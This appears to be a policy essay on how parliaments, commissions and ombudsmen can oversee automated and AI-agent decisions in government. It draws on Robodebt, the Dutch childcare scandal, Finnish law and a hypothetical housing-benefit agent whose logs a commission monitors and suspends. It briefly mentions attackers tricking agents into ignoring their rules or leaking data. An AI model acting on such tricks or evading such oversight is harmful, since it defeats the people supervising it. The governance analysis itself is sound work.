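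As issued, the memorandum gives the people inside an agency access, the power to approve and a form of suspension power, which is more than many outside bodies have. But the memorandum, whose title begins "Accelerating Federal Use of AI", also requires the chief AI officer to promote AI in the agency as well as manage its risks. These duties can conflict when a system is already late, because the officer may have to decide whether to waive a test that would delay it further. The teams in the UAE's ministries, which introduce agents and also choose how to measure their success, have a similar conflict.

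Publishing the waivers lets outsiders object to them. But an agency needs a waiver only for a system it has classified as high-impact, so an agency that wants to avoid the minimum practices has a reason not to classify the system that way. A reader who knows enough about a system to doubt its classification may find some of these cases in the agencies' public inventories of AI uses.

### Why one-off approvals do not suit agents

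Boards often do their work at fixed points, such as the start of a project. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically. The others relied on the units that already handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. These units are separate from the project teams and can veto projects.

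A project team goes to these units when it makes a change, such as starting a project, processing a new kind of data, turning a trial into an internal prototype or adding a feature. After the approval, nobody has to review the project again until the next such change. Several officials described the relationship as adversarial, and some admitted that they cut a project down before showing it to the compliance units.

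The researchers derive five requirements for governing agents from earlier literature. When an agent works across several units, those units must divide responsibility for it. Somebody must be able to see what each agent is doing, through an index of agents and real-time monitoring. Tests must cover the whole system on its actual task and compare it with the staff who do the work now. Security staff must prepare for attackers who trick an agent into ignoring its rules or leaking data. Independent auditors must check all of this, although no established method for auditing agents existed when the researchers wrote.

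One-off approvals work fairly well for the testing requirement but badly for the monitoring requirement. An agent takes so many actions across so many databases that consulting a separate compliance unit on each one would bring both to a halt. An agent's behaviour can also change without any event that would send the team back for approval, for instance when another office alters a register the agent reads. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want to spread supervision to the staff who work with the agent every day, while keeping some central oversight because the agent may influence those staff.

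Their evidence is thinner than the "strong evidence" they claim. Six people, recruited through a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, described how their agencies govern ordinary digital projects. The researchers only infer, though plausibly, that agents will make the difficulties worse. The officials also reported that projects ran more smoothly when compliance experts sat on the steering team. But most of these officials wanted the projects to succeed, and a smoother approval may simply be a weaker check. They also said that colleagues outside the digital units had little time or skill to spare, so it is unclear who would do the daily supervising.

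### How Robodebt worked and why it was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case for an outside body, and it also shows the risk of giving one too little power. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) recounts how the welfare agency, Centrelink, used automated calculations from 2016 to 2019 to claim debts from more than 400,000 people, many of them poor. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has since proposed a law on automated decisions.

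Centrelink paid benefits by the fortnight and reduced them according to what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, usually a year. The software divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. Where the two differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain. If the person could not produce old payslips, Centrelink used the average and claimed a debt.

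Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job and earns A$1,000 in each of the next 13. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The software applies her average income to the fortnights when she received benefits and calculates that she was overpaid A$200 each time, a debt of A$2,600, even though she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

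The averaging was unlawful because the law tied each payment to actual income in a fortnight, and an average matches what someone earned in a particular fortnight only if their pay never changed. Centrelink therefore had no proof that the debts existed, and it left people to disprove them. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found in July 2023 that the heavy reliance on automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

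Chaney is only partly right to argue that nobody identified the problem because there was no proper independent oversight. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging of this kind would not comply with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside individual debts because an average did not prove them. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the scheme carried on for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not establish that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

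People inside government who knew about the legal problem lacked the independence or authority to stop the scheme, and the independent Ombudsman did not have the information. It took until November 2019 for the government to concede in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. A class action settlement followed. The minister Bill Shorten later moved that the House apologise to the victims and to the Centrelink staff who had dealt with them.

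### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation in general. Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The audits would cover the technology as well as fairness, bias and how easily people can use the service.

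iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that in November 2023 the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and said it would consider both a legal framework and a statutory agency to audit automated decisions. Both recommendations use the word "consider", so a department can spend years considering the proposals and still claim to have complied. Chaney now accuses the government of breaking a promise to introduce the framework and establish the agency, but it promised only to consider them.

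The consideration has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) acknowledged that a system's safeguards depended on the law that authorised it. Its example of a law with fuller safeguards concerned a register of text message senders. The consultation ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews, and two months later her department was still consulting.

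Some of the 2023 findings led to more concrete proposals, including a government bill of October 2024 that would place a statutory duty on agency heads to help the Ombudsman with investigations. In *Second Reading Speech*, the opposition politician Paul Fletcher (2024) supposed that agency heads generally did this already. After Robodebt, that is a weak basis for leaving the matter to custom. A supervising body that has to rely on the goodwill of the people it investigates will struggle to get help when it most needs it.

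Knowing which systems exist is an even more basic form of access. The Information Commissioner's office looked at 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. According to IDM, only four disclosed that they do so. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. One agency stated publicly that it does not use AI without human oversight, while other evidence showed that it automates fee calculations in its online portal. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI.

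The wording of a supervising body's remit also determines which systems it can supervise. Since December 2025, Australian agencies have had to keep an internal register of AI uses, assess their impact and name accountable officials. Chaney points out that this policy does not cover automation without AI, which includes both Robodebt and the aged-care tool. A commission that could supervise only AI would have had no power over either system, although the scandals over them led Australians to ask for a commission.

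### The disability-insurance bill

While the general framework was pending, parliament extended automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government's 2026 bill, as introduced, contained the clause Ed Santow criticised, which covered "evaluative determinations" by computer systems. Under that clause, a system could exercise discretion and also form a "state of mind".

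Many statutes allow an official to act once she is "satisfied" that a condition holds, but a computer is not satisfied of anything in the legal sense. Drafters usually solve this by treating the computer's decision as that of a person or body named in the law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) suggests the minister, a senior figure such as the department's secretary, or the agency itself if it has legal personality. This leaves someone to hold accountable, but it also means that an agency's chief executive may, in law, have formed thousands of judgements about disabled people she has never heard of.

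Reviewing such a judgement is difficult. A tribunal normally asks what the official took into account and whether it would reach the same view. Chaney's paper, which predates the bill, says that with the planned NDIS tool, the tribunal could only order a new assessment and have the department enter the answers into the tool again. A second run will reproduce any fault in the tool itself.

A law that New Zealand's parliament passed in May 2026 extends automation in the welfare system, but the minister said it would apply to decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion" (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). Officials can still misjudge which decisions are straightforward, as calculating a debt by averaging must have looked straightforward to the designers of Robodebt.

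The Australian bill passed on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The government had agreed to amendments in both houses, but it is unconfirmed whether those amendments changed the clause on evaluative determinations.

### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. Under the bill, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, rather than a new commission, would review and audit automated systems and oversee a public register of them.

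The most detailed public summary of the bill is OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on an independent site that tracks the Australian parliament. The summary was written by software and, according to the site, may contain errors. By its account, the bill would regulate automation permitted by other laws and generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. Agencies would assess the risks before automating significant decisions, tell the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. For high-risk uses, a human would have to be able to override the result.

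If the summary is accurate, the Ombudsman would gain considerable access and publicity but little power to intervene. Agencies would assess their own risks, and the summary lists no power for the Ombudsman to approve a system, suspend it or order redress for everyone affected. Confirming this would require checking the clauses themselves. The exceptions determine whether the bar on automating discretion would apply to the NDIS.

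The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. The government is preparing its own and probably will not support Chaney's, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*. In late November OPAX still listed the bill as before parliament, with no recorded votes and no stage after its introduction. It may be more useful as a draft for the Attorney-General to borrow from. Chaney's evidence of public support is a survey of her own constituency, in which nearly 80 per cent of 761 responses favoured independent oversight, but people who answer such a survey are probably more worried about automation than their neighbours.

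### A commission for housing benefit

Suppose an AI agent decides housing benefit for 300,000 tenants. It checks incomes, reads the property register, starts and stops payments, and refers suspected overpayments to a separate debt office. A statute sets up a commission outside the housing department, with its own engineers and caseworkers. The commission receives a continuous copy of the agent's logs, including the data behind each action. The agent needs the commission's approval to operate and to gain any new permissions. The commission can suspend one type of action or the whole agent, and it can order the housing department or the debt office to correct groups of cases. It can also publish its findings, which go to parliament as well.

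On 1 March two large landlords merge, and the property register shows a new owner for 4,000 homes. The new owner does not match the tenancy agreements, so the agent asks the tenants for new ones within 14 days. Of the 4,000 tenants, 2,600 send something it accepts. The agent treats the other 1,400 as having moved out. On 15 March, under a rule that works well enough for tenants who really have moved, it stops their benefit, which averages €600 a month, and asks the debt office to reclaim the previous month's payment.

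The commission's software normally counts about 40 payments a month stopped for this reason, so 1,400 in a day stand out. A caseworker draws 20 of the files at random and spends a little over three hours on them. In 19, the tenant still lives at the same address and pays rent. All 20 homes belong to the merged company.

On 17 March the commission suspends only one of the agent's actions, stopping payments because of a mismatched landlord. The agent continues its other work, so new applicants do not have to wait. Under the statute, tenants keep receiving the last correct amount during the suspension. If 70 of the 1,400 have moved, paying them for another month costs €42,000, whereas stopping payments to everyone for that month would withhold €798,000 in rent money from the other 1,330.

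The commission can justify suspending an agent without being certain that its decisions are wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a stopped payment is wrong, *L* the harm of wrongly stopping it and *C* the harm of wrongly continuing it. Suspension does less expected harm when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If wrongly stopping a rent payment is three times as harmful as wrongly continuing one, the threshold is one in four. The estimate of *p* from the sample is near 95 per cent. The threshold would be higher for an agent whose suspension left people without any service, so the statute should specify the fallback rather than leave it to a hurried decision on the day.

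Redress takes longer. The commission orders the housing department to pay the arrears and any late fees, and the debt office to withdraw its claims until a caseworker has checked them. Two weeks later, the commission compares its list with the bank records and finds that 40 tenants are still unpaid because the agent had marked their accounts as closed. The department corrects those accounts by hand. It then changes the rule so that a new landlord alone no longer counts as evidence of a move. It tests the change on all 4,000 cases before the commission lets the agent resume.

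Without access to the logs, the commission would have had to wait for complaints. Each tenant would have seen only a letter about a missing document, and it might have taken weeks for anyone to connect the cases. Without the power to suspend the agent, the commission could have proved the fault but then done no more than write to the minister. Australia's aged-care tool stayed in use between April 2026, when the Ombudsman's office confirmed that it was investigating, and the critical report in October. The legal power to suspend an agent is also not enough if only the department's engineers know how to withdraw the agent's permission to stop payments.

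Once the agent had stopped doing harm, it would be easy to overlook that the commission could not order redress, but 1,330 tenants would still lack their money. If one in five appealed successfully, 266 would get it back and 1,064 would not. The commission's remit also has to cover every office where the agent acts, because an order that bound only the housing department would leave the debt office free to pursue its claims.

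Approval would have helped least in this example, since a test before launch would probably not have included a merger of landlords. It would have helped most with Robodebt, where a commission could have stopped the scheme before the first letter went out by refusing to approve it until it had seen the legal advice.

A board inside the housing department could have dealt with the merger even faster, because its chair could have called the engineers. But stopped payments look like savings in the department's accounts, and the board's members may have approved the rule that produced them. The board also has no authority over the debt office. The board should therefore watch the agent every day and correct the errors it finds, while the commission reads the same logs and intervenes when the board does not.

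### Delay, cost and duplication

Delays in approval can do harm. Suppose the housing agent would cut the wait for a first payment from 30 days to two, for 5,000 new applicants a month. If approval takes three months, 15,000 people each wait four weeks longer than necessary. The German officials' accounts of repeated rounds with compliance units suggest that such delays are common, and that teams respond by concealing their ambitions.

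A deadline for the commission helps, but the law must specify what happens if the commission misses it. Automatic approval would let a department get its system through by overwhelming the commission with documents, while automatic refusal would give the commission no reason to hurry. A better default is a limited trial, in which the agent prepares decisions for a few thousand applicants and officials make the final decisions. Low-risk uses need only an entry in the register. A strong suspension power also makes it safer to approve a system quickly, because a mistaken approval does less harm when somebody can reverse it within days.

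Supervision costs little compared with a failure on the scale of Robodebt. The trade site Public Spectrum put the additional funding for the Ombudsman's investigations at A$2.3 million over four years and A$700,000 a year after that. Under Robodebt, the government collected roughly A$750 million that it was not entitled to. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of supervision, because the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and did not stop it. The funding also would not pay for engineers to read the logs of agents across the whole government. A commission that could do this would cost far more, and a legislature should expect it to show what it finds.

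Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen each have limits as supervisors, although critics can also say that they already do this work. Courts can declare a scheme unlawful, but somebody has to bring a case, and with Robodebt this took three years. Tribunals correct individual decisions, which did nothing for people who never appealed. An ombudsman can investigate a whole system but normally ends with recommendations. Having many bodies does not guarantee that one of them will act. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators had some responsibility for AI but none coordinated them, and concluded that people would be left without redress.

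Expanding an existing body, as recommendation 17.2 allows and Chaney proposes, avoids much of the duplication. The Australian Ombudsman already publishes a guide to automated decisions, has staff who handle complaints, and can see when many complaints concern the same system. But the office would need more staff. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

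An ombudsman should probably not have the power to approve AI agents. If the office approved the housing agent in January and tenants complained in March, it would be investigating its own judgement and would have a reason to find the agent sound. A legislature that wants both approval and independent investigation would do better to give approval to a separate commission, even though the two bodies would duplicate some work.

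## Making a supervising body answerable to parliament

A commission that can suspend an AI housing agent has considerable public power, but its members are unelected. In a parliamentary democracy, such power normally comes from voters through a chain of delegation. Voters elect a parliament, parliament keeps a government in office or removes it, a minister directs a department, and officials decide cases. Officials who hand cases to an AI agent add a link to this chain. Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) describes accountability as running back up the chain, with each party answering to the one that gave it the work. Software cannot be held accountable, so the last accountable person in the chain is the official who runs the agent.

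A board sits between the minister and the officials in the chain of command, so parliament normally learns of its findings only if the minister passes them on. A commission is outside that chain and reports directly to parliament, so members get an account that the minister has not edited.

But a commission also gives the minister someone to blame. In the housing example, the commission approved an agent that later stopped the rent money of 1,330 tenants who were entitled to it. The minister can tell parliament that independent experts approved the agent, and the commission's chair can reply that the department never mentioned the rule about landlords. Both statements may be true, so the statute should set out who answers for what. The minister answers for the agent's goals, rules and decisions, even after the commission has approved them. The chair answers for approvals and suspensions,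 including a suspension that leaves people worse off. She must explain her decisions to parliament even though the rules protecting the commission's independence stop the minister from giving it orders.

### What a minister answers for

Ministerial responsibility requires ministers to account to parliament for their departments' failures. They seldom resign over them, although the rule is often taken to require it. In 1954 the British agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned after his officials mishandled the disposal of farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset. The Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then explained ministers' duties to the House of Commons. A minister must defend an official who followed the minister's orders or policy. If an official makes a minor mistake, the minister accepts responsibility and corrects it. A minister need not defend conduct that he disapproves of and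 knew nothing about, but he must still tell parliament what happened.

These distinctions apply fairly well to AI agents. If the housing agent stops payments under a rule the minister approved, she has to defend the rule or change it. If the agent ignores a limit on its authority, she doesn't have to defend what it did, but she must explain how it was able to do it.

### Carltona, and whether it covers an AI agent

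British law lets officials use ministers' powers because ministers answer for what the officials do. The principle is named after *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1943. An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning the company's food factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter himself. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. He held that the official's decision was legally the minister's own, and that the minister had to answer for it in parliament.

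The argument for extending the principle to AI agents starts from Greene's reasons for it. No minister can decide 300,000 housing claims herself, so staff or software must decide them in her name. The law accepts this because parliament can still call her to account, and it can do so whether she relies on staff or software. Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it would have to answer for that choice. A minister who gave child protection cases to an untested agent could be made to answer in the same way.

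The opposing argument is that officials do more than make decisions. A civil servant has her own legal duties, can refuse an unlawful instruction, and can tell the minister why she made a decision. Some of the clearest warnings about Australia's Robodebt scheme came from government lawyers. Ministers rely on such people when they answer to parliament, but the reasons an AI agent gives for a decision may have played no part in it.

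Many powers also require a person to have made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. The tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to forgive the interest, so there had been no decision. The third judge dissented, thinking the law should adapt to automation. The majority's approach lets a government disown messages its software has sent to citizens.

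The British parliament has dealt with the problem by statute in one area. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. This suggests the drafters did not trust the *Carltona* principle to cover computers, although they may only have wanted to remove a doubt. The principle has limits for people too. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a more junior minister had considered the detention order, which the law required the Secretary of State to do personally.

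An agent's technical permissions do not settle the question either. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can show that an agent existed and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They propose an elaborate registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person, but their point about current protocols does not depend on it. The housing department's access records may prove that the agent had permission to stop a payment, but they cannot prove that the minister had the power to give that permission.

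This matters little for fixed calculations such as pensions. For decisions that involve discretion or coercion, it is better for courts to refuse to extend the *Carltona* principle to AI agents and for governments to ask parliament for a specific power. Asking takes time, but it lets parliament decide which functions an agent may perform and which official answers for them. If courts extended the principle, ministers could hand over those functions without any debate.

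### Four tests of answerability

Whether parliament can really hold anyone to account for an AI system comes down to four things.

1. Parliament gets the facts, including the unwelcome ones, early enough to use them.
2. It can question the people responsible and press them when an answer is incomplete.
3. It can impose a consequence that those people would want to avoid.
4. It can change the system, or stop it.

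The first three tests follow Bovens's definition of accountability. The fourth is needed because dismissing a minister does not fix an agent, which keeps applying the same rule under her successor. All four apply to both the department that runs the system and the body that supervises it. Parliaments have several tools, but none passes all four tests by itself.

| Tool | Facts | Questioning | Consequence | Change |
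|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Chosen by the body that reports, often months late | None | None | None |
| Committee hearing | Depends on what witnesses disclose | Strong | Criticism, which may lead to a dismissal | Recommendations |
| Written question | Narrow | One round at a time | Embarrassment at most | None |
| Time-limited authorisation | Good, if renewal requires evidence | In the renewal debate | Loss of the authority | At each expiry |
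| Veto over deployment rules | The rules and the minister's reasons | Usually a short debate | Defeat of the rules | Can block, usually cannot amend |

A department can easily produce a reassuring annual report. On the day the housing agent wrongly stopped so many payments, more than 99 per cent of its 300,000 tenants were unaffected, and the department could truthfully report that figure. A report is more useful if the statute lists what it must contain, such as every suspension, every group of cases the department had to correct, and every recommendation the minister refused.

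Committee members can press a witness at a hearing, but the witness may not be free to answer. Under long-standing government guidance, British civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. A civil service engineer who knows why an AI agent failed can therefore say only what the minister allows. The chair of a commission does not have this restriction, which is one of the best reasons for having a commission.

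Written questions take a member very little effort and leave a public record, but the government decides how much of each question to answer. Sylvia Lim, an opposition member in Singapore, asked about the country's voluntary framework for agentic AI. She asked how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when no rule explicitly requires disclosure, and what would trigger a move to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its written answer of 6 May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users from the start that they are dealing with an agent. On enforceable standards, it said it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

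The answer did not specify a trigger. The framework covers organisations in general rather than government agencies, so it could not settle who is accountable for a ministry's own agents. Lim did get a clear statement of what the ministry expects, which she can quote if an organisation ignores it. But the exchange gave parliament few facts and no way to impose consequences or change anything.

Under a time-limited authorisation, the legal power to use an agent expires on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, which puts the burden on the government to justify continued use. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes such sunset clauses for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also proposes tying each authorisation to a specified use, so that an agency would need a new assessment and a new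 authorisation to use the system for anything else. This is important for agents because giving one access to another database can change what it does without anyone buying a new system. The paper also calls for mandatory incident reporting, which would give members of parliament evidence to consider when deciding on renewal.

However, parliaments tend to renew temporary powers. The House of Commons had to renew those in Britain's Coronavirus Act every six months, and in September 2020 it did so by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate. The government did give up some of the powers over the following year, perhaps partly because it would have had to defend them. The pressure to renew would be greater with an AI agent. After two years the housing department may have no caseworkers left who could take over 300,000 claims, in which case ending the agent's powers would leave tenants without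 their rent. Letting each power expire separately would help. Parliament could then withdraw the agent's authority to stop payments while the agent went on paying new claimants, and could require the department to keep enough staff to decide contested cases by hand.

A veto over deployment rules gives parliament indirect control over individual systems. Parliament passes a general law, the minister makes detailed rules under it, and members can reject those rules. In Britain, most such rules take effect unless one of the two Houses objects within about 40 days, and the Commons last rejected rules of this kind in 1979. Members usually cannot amend the rules, so a member who only thinks the housing agent should give tenants more than 14 days to send in a new agreement must accept that deadline or reject all the rules. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot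 give one chamber a veto over executive action, so a similar scheme there would need a different legal form. Some legislatures go further and approve specific systems themselves.

Used together, these tools make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose a commission reports to parliament within ten days of any suspension, a committee can then summon both the minister and the chair, and the agent's authority expires after two years. Parliament would learn of the housing failure in March instead of the following spring. It could compare the minister's account with the chair's, and the minister would know that she needed parliament's votes to renew the agent's authority.

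### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch parliament eventually brought down a government over a scandal in which software played a part, but it took years to obtain the facts. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax office, which administers a benefit that helps parents pay for childcare, used a risk classification model to help decide which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications got no information about why the score was high.

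A supervising body with authority over the model alone would have seen only part of the scandal. Officials, not the model, took the families' money, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts accepted until 2019. Under this reading, a parent who had made a small mistake, or could not prove that she had paid her own share of the fees, might have to repay the benefit for a whole year. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The model also did not select all the victims. In one well-known group of cases from 2014, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

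Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the matter for years with written questions and requests for documents. The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members the information they ask for, unless this would harm the interest of the state. But ministers gave late or incomplete answers, and the government routinely withheld papers that contained officials' personal views on policy. In a memo of March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had acted wrongly towards the families in the 2014 cases and should compensate them. This was the most important paper the two members did not see, and parliament did not get it until late 2020.

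By then parliament had set up a committee, chaired by Chris van Dam, which questioned ministers and officials in public and under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, the tax office, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed a law that made too little allowance for hardship. The government of Mark Rutte resigned in January 2021.

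On the third test, consequences, the penalty was lighter than it seems, because an election was due in two months anyway, Rutte's party won it, and he led the next government too. The change in access to information may matter more in the long run. The government gave up much of its practice of withholding internal advice, and since 2021 ministers have sent parliament many of the briefing papers behind their letters. Many families waited years for compensation. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that government, parliament and courts had all failed people, and that it could happen again.

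The inquiry's power to question under oath was decisive, but parliament used it only after two persistent members and several journalists had uncovered most of what had happened. If a commission had held the model's list of indicators and the legal advice, and had been required to report to parliament, members might have had the essential facts in 2017.

### Finland: named officials and a general law

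In Finland, parliamentary scrutiny led to a change in the law before any comparable scandal occurred. The change owed much to two parts of the constitution. One requires any use of public power to be based on an act of parliament. The other makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and allows a person whose rights they have violated to seek damages and their punishment.

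The Finnish tax administration had been issuing many tax decisions without an official reviewing each case. After complaints, Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, examined the practice. In November 2019 she concluded that it had no adequate basis in law and that it was unclear which official was responsible for an automated decision. Finland's parliament elects the ombudsman, who reports to it, so members of parliament did not depend on the ministry for an account of the practice.

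Meanwhile the Constitutional Law Committee had run into the same problem. The committee consists of members of parliament, who hear legal experts and decide whether bills comply with the constitution, as a constitutional court does in many other countries. When it examined bills on the immigration service in 2018 and 2019, it objected that automation must not leave official responsibility unclear. It called on the government to look into general legislation instead of separate fixes for each agency.

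The resulting law took effect in May 2023. An authority may automate a decision only if the case requires no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance. The authority must adopt each automated procedure by a formal decision, specify who is responsible for it, monitor its quality and publish information about it. It must also tell people when a decision about them was automated, and a human official must handle any request for review.

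This arrangement does well on all four tests. Parliament learned of the problem from its own ombudsman, the law now identifies people who can be questioned, those people face legal consequences, and parliament wrote the conditions. The arrangement does well partly because it excludes the hardest cases. A system that learns from data, or an AI agent that chooses its own steps, does not follow rules written in advance, so it is not allowed to make the decision, although officials may use such tools to prepare one.

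A critic might call this a way of avoiding the problem, and a government that expects large savings from agents will find it too strict. It is also unclear whether a country could name an official as responsible for an agent whose behaviour she cannot foresee, since she might simply end up taking the blame. In Finland the named official answers for rules she can read and test. For an agent, she could reasonably answer for narrower things, such as whether anyone had tested it on this kind of case, what limits it had, and how soon she acted on a warning.

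### New York's LOADinG Act

New York's legislature tried to make state agencies report to it directly. In 2024 it passed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. The version she signed required continuing and meaningful human review whenever an agency used an automated system to decide on public benefits, or in other ways that materially affect people's rights. An agency had to assess each such system for accuracy, bias and privacy risks before using it and at least every two years afterwards. It had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both chambers 30 days before the system went into use, and publish it. If the assessment found discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system. Agencies that already used such systems had a year to disclose them.

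In theory, this arrangement meets the first test better than almost anything else in this field, because legislators would receive the facts before a system started. Its weakness is that the agency would write its own assessment, as under Chaney's bill in Australia.

The legislature then amended the act in February 2025 under an agreement with the governor, as is common in New York. The amended law appears to be much narrower. It centres on public lists of the automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions, and on an inventory of AI systems kept by the state's Office of Information Technology Services. Legislators can learn from an inventory that a system exists, which is more than the Australian parliament knows about many agencies, but not whether the system works. What agencies have reported so far is unconfirmed, as is whether any legislative committee has acted on it. Until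 that is known, the LOADinG Act mainly shows what a legislature wanted and is weaker evidence of what reporting achieves.

### The European Parliament's resolution of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Its members (MEPs) want closer parliamentary scrutiny of AI in public administration and democratic processes, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. They say AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. They also want the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to include a right to algorithmic transparency, which would mean clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions.

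The resolution is not binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. Its most concrete proposal is a European Parliament AI observatory, an administrative unit that would support the committees at no extra cost. The observatory's tasks would include evaluating AI laws after they take effect and analysing how AI alters the balance between the EU's institutions, according to Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*.

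Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, the Greek member who prepared the resolution, argues in his draft report (2026) that Parliament repeatedly struggles to get relevant data and knows less than the institutions it is supposed to scrutinise. He concludes that, as public administrations use more AI, Parliament needs its own analysts to assess that use independently. Under the draft, the observatory would attend meetings of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, but would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. The final text may differ from the draft.

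The observatory would help with the first test and, by preparing members, with the second. It would improve analysis of the information already available, but the draft gives it no power to demand logs or test results. The consequences would have to come from elsewhere. Parliament can dismiss the entire European Commission, the EU's executive, by a two-thirds majority, but that is far too drastic a response to a faulty algorithm. It cannot remove a minister in a member state, where most decisions about citizens are made, so the draft's call for closer cooperation with national parliaments makes sense.

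Some members want more. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian social democrat, complained that the Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, works inefficiently and is not under Parliament's direct control, the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) reported. He would replace this arrangement with a specialised European agency. An agency would not necessarily be more answerable, since that depends on what its founding law requires it to tell Parliament. *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), addressed to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, instead calls for a standing committee on AI and robotics as a focal point for scrutiny. Unlike an observatory, a committee of members can question a commissioner in public.

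### Whether members have the time and expertise

An obvious objection to making the supervising body answerable to parliament is that members are busy generalists who deal with constituents, budgets and wars. Most of them could not read an agent's logs, and hearings on technical subjects can turn into speeches. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African parliament's committee on digital technologies, accepts part of this objection. She told a May 2026 webinar held by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide association of parliaments, that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand (summarised in IPU, *Parliamentary oversight of AI*, 2026).

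A parliamentary committee has too little time to examine every AI system closely. Suppose a government runs 200 systems and the committee can spare three hours a quarter for them. That gives each system less than four minutes a year. If a commission picks out the six that most need attention, the committee can spend two hours on each, which is enough to question a minister and the commission's chair properly. But this could let the commission decide what parliament hears about, including which of its own failures. The committee should therefore choose one or two of the six itself, from complaints to members' offices or at random.

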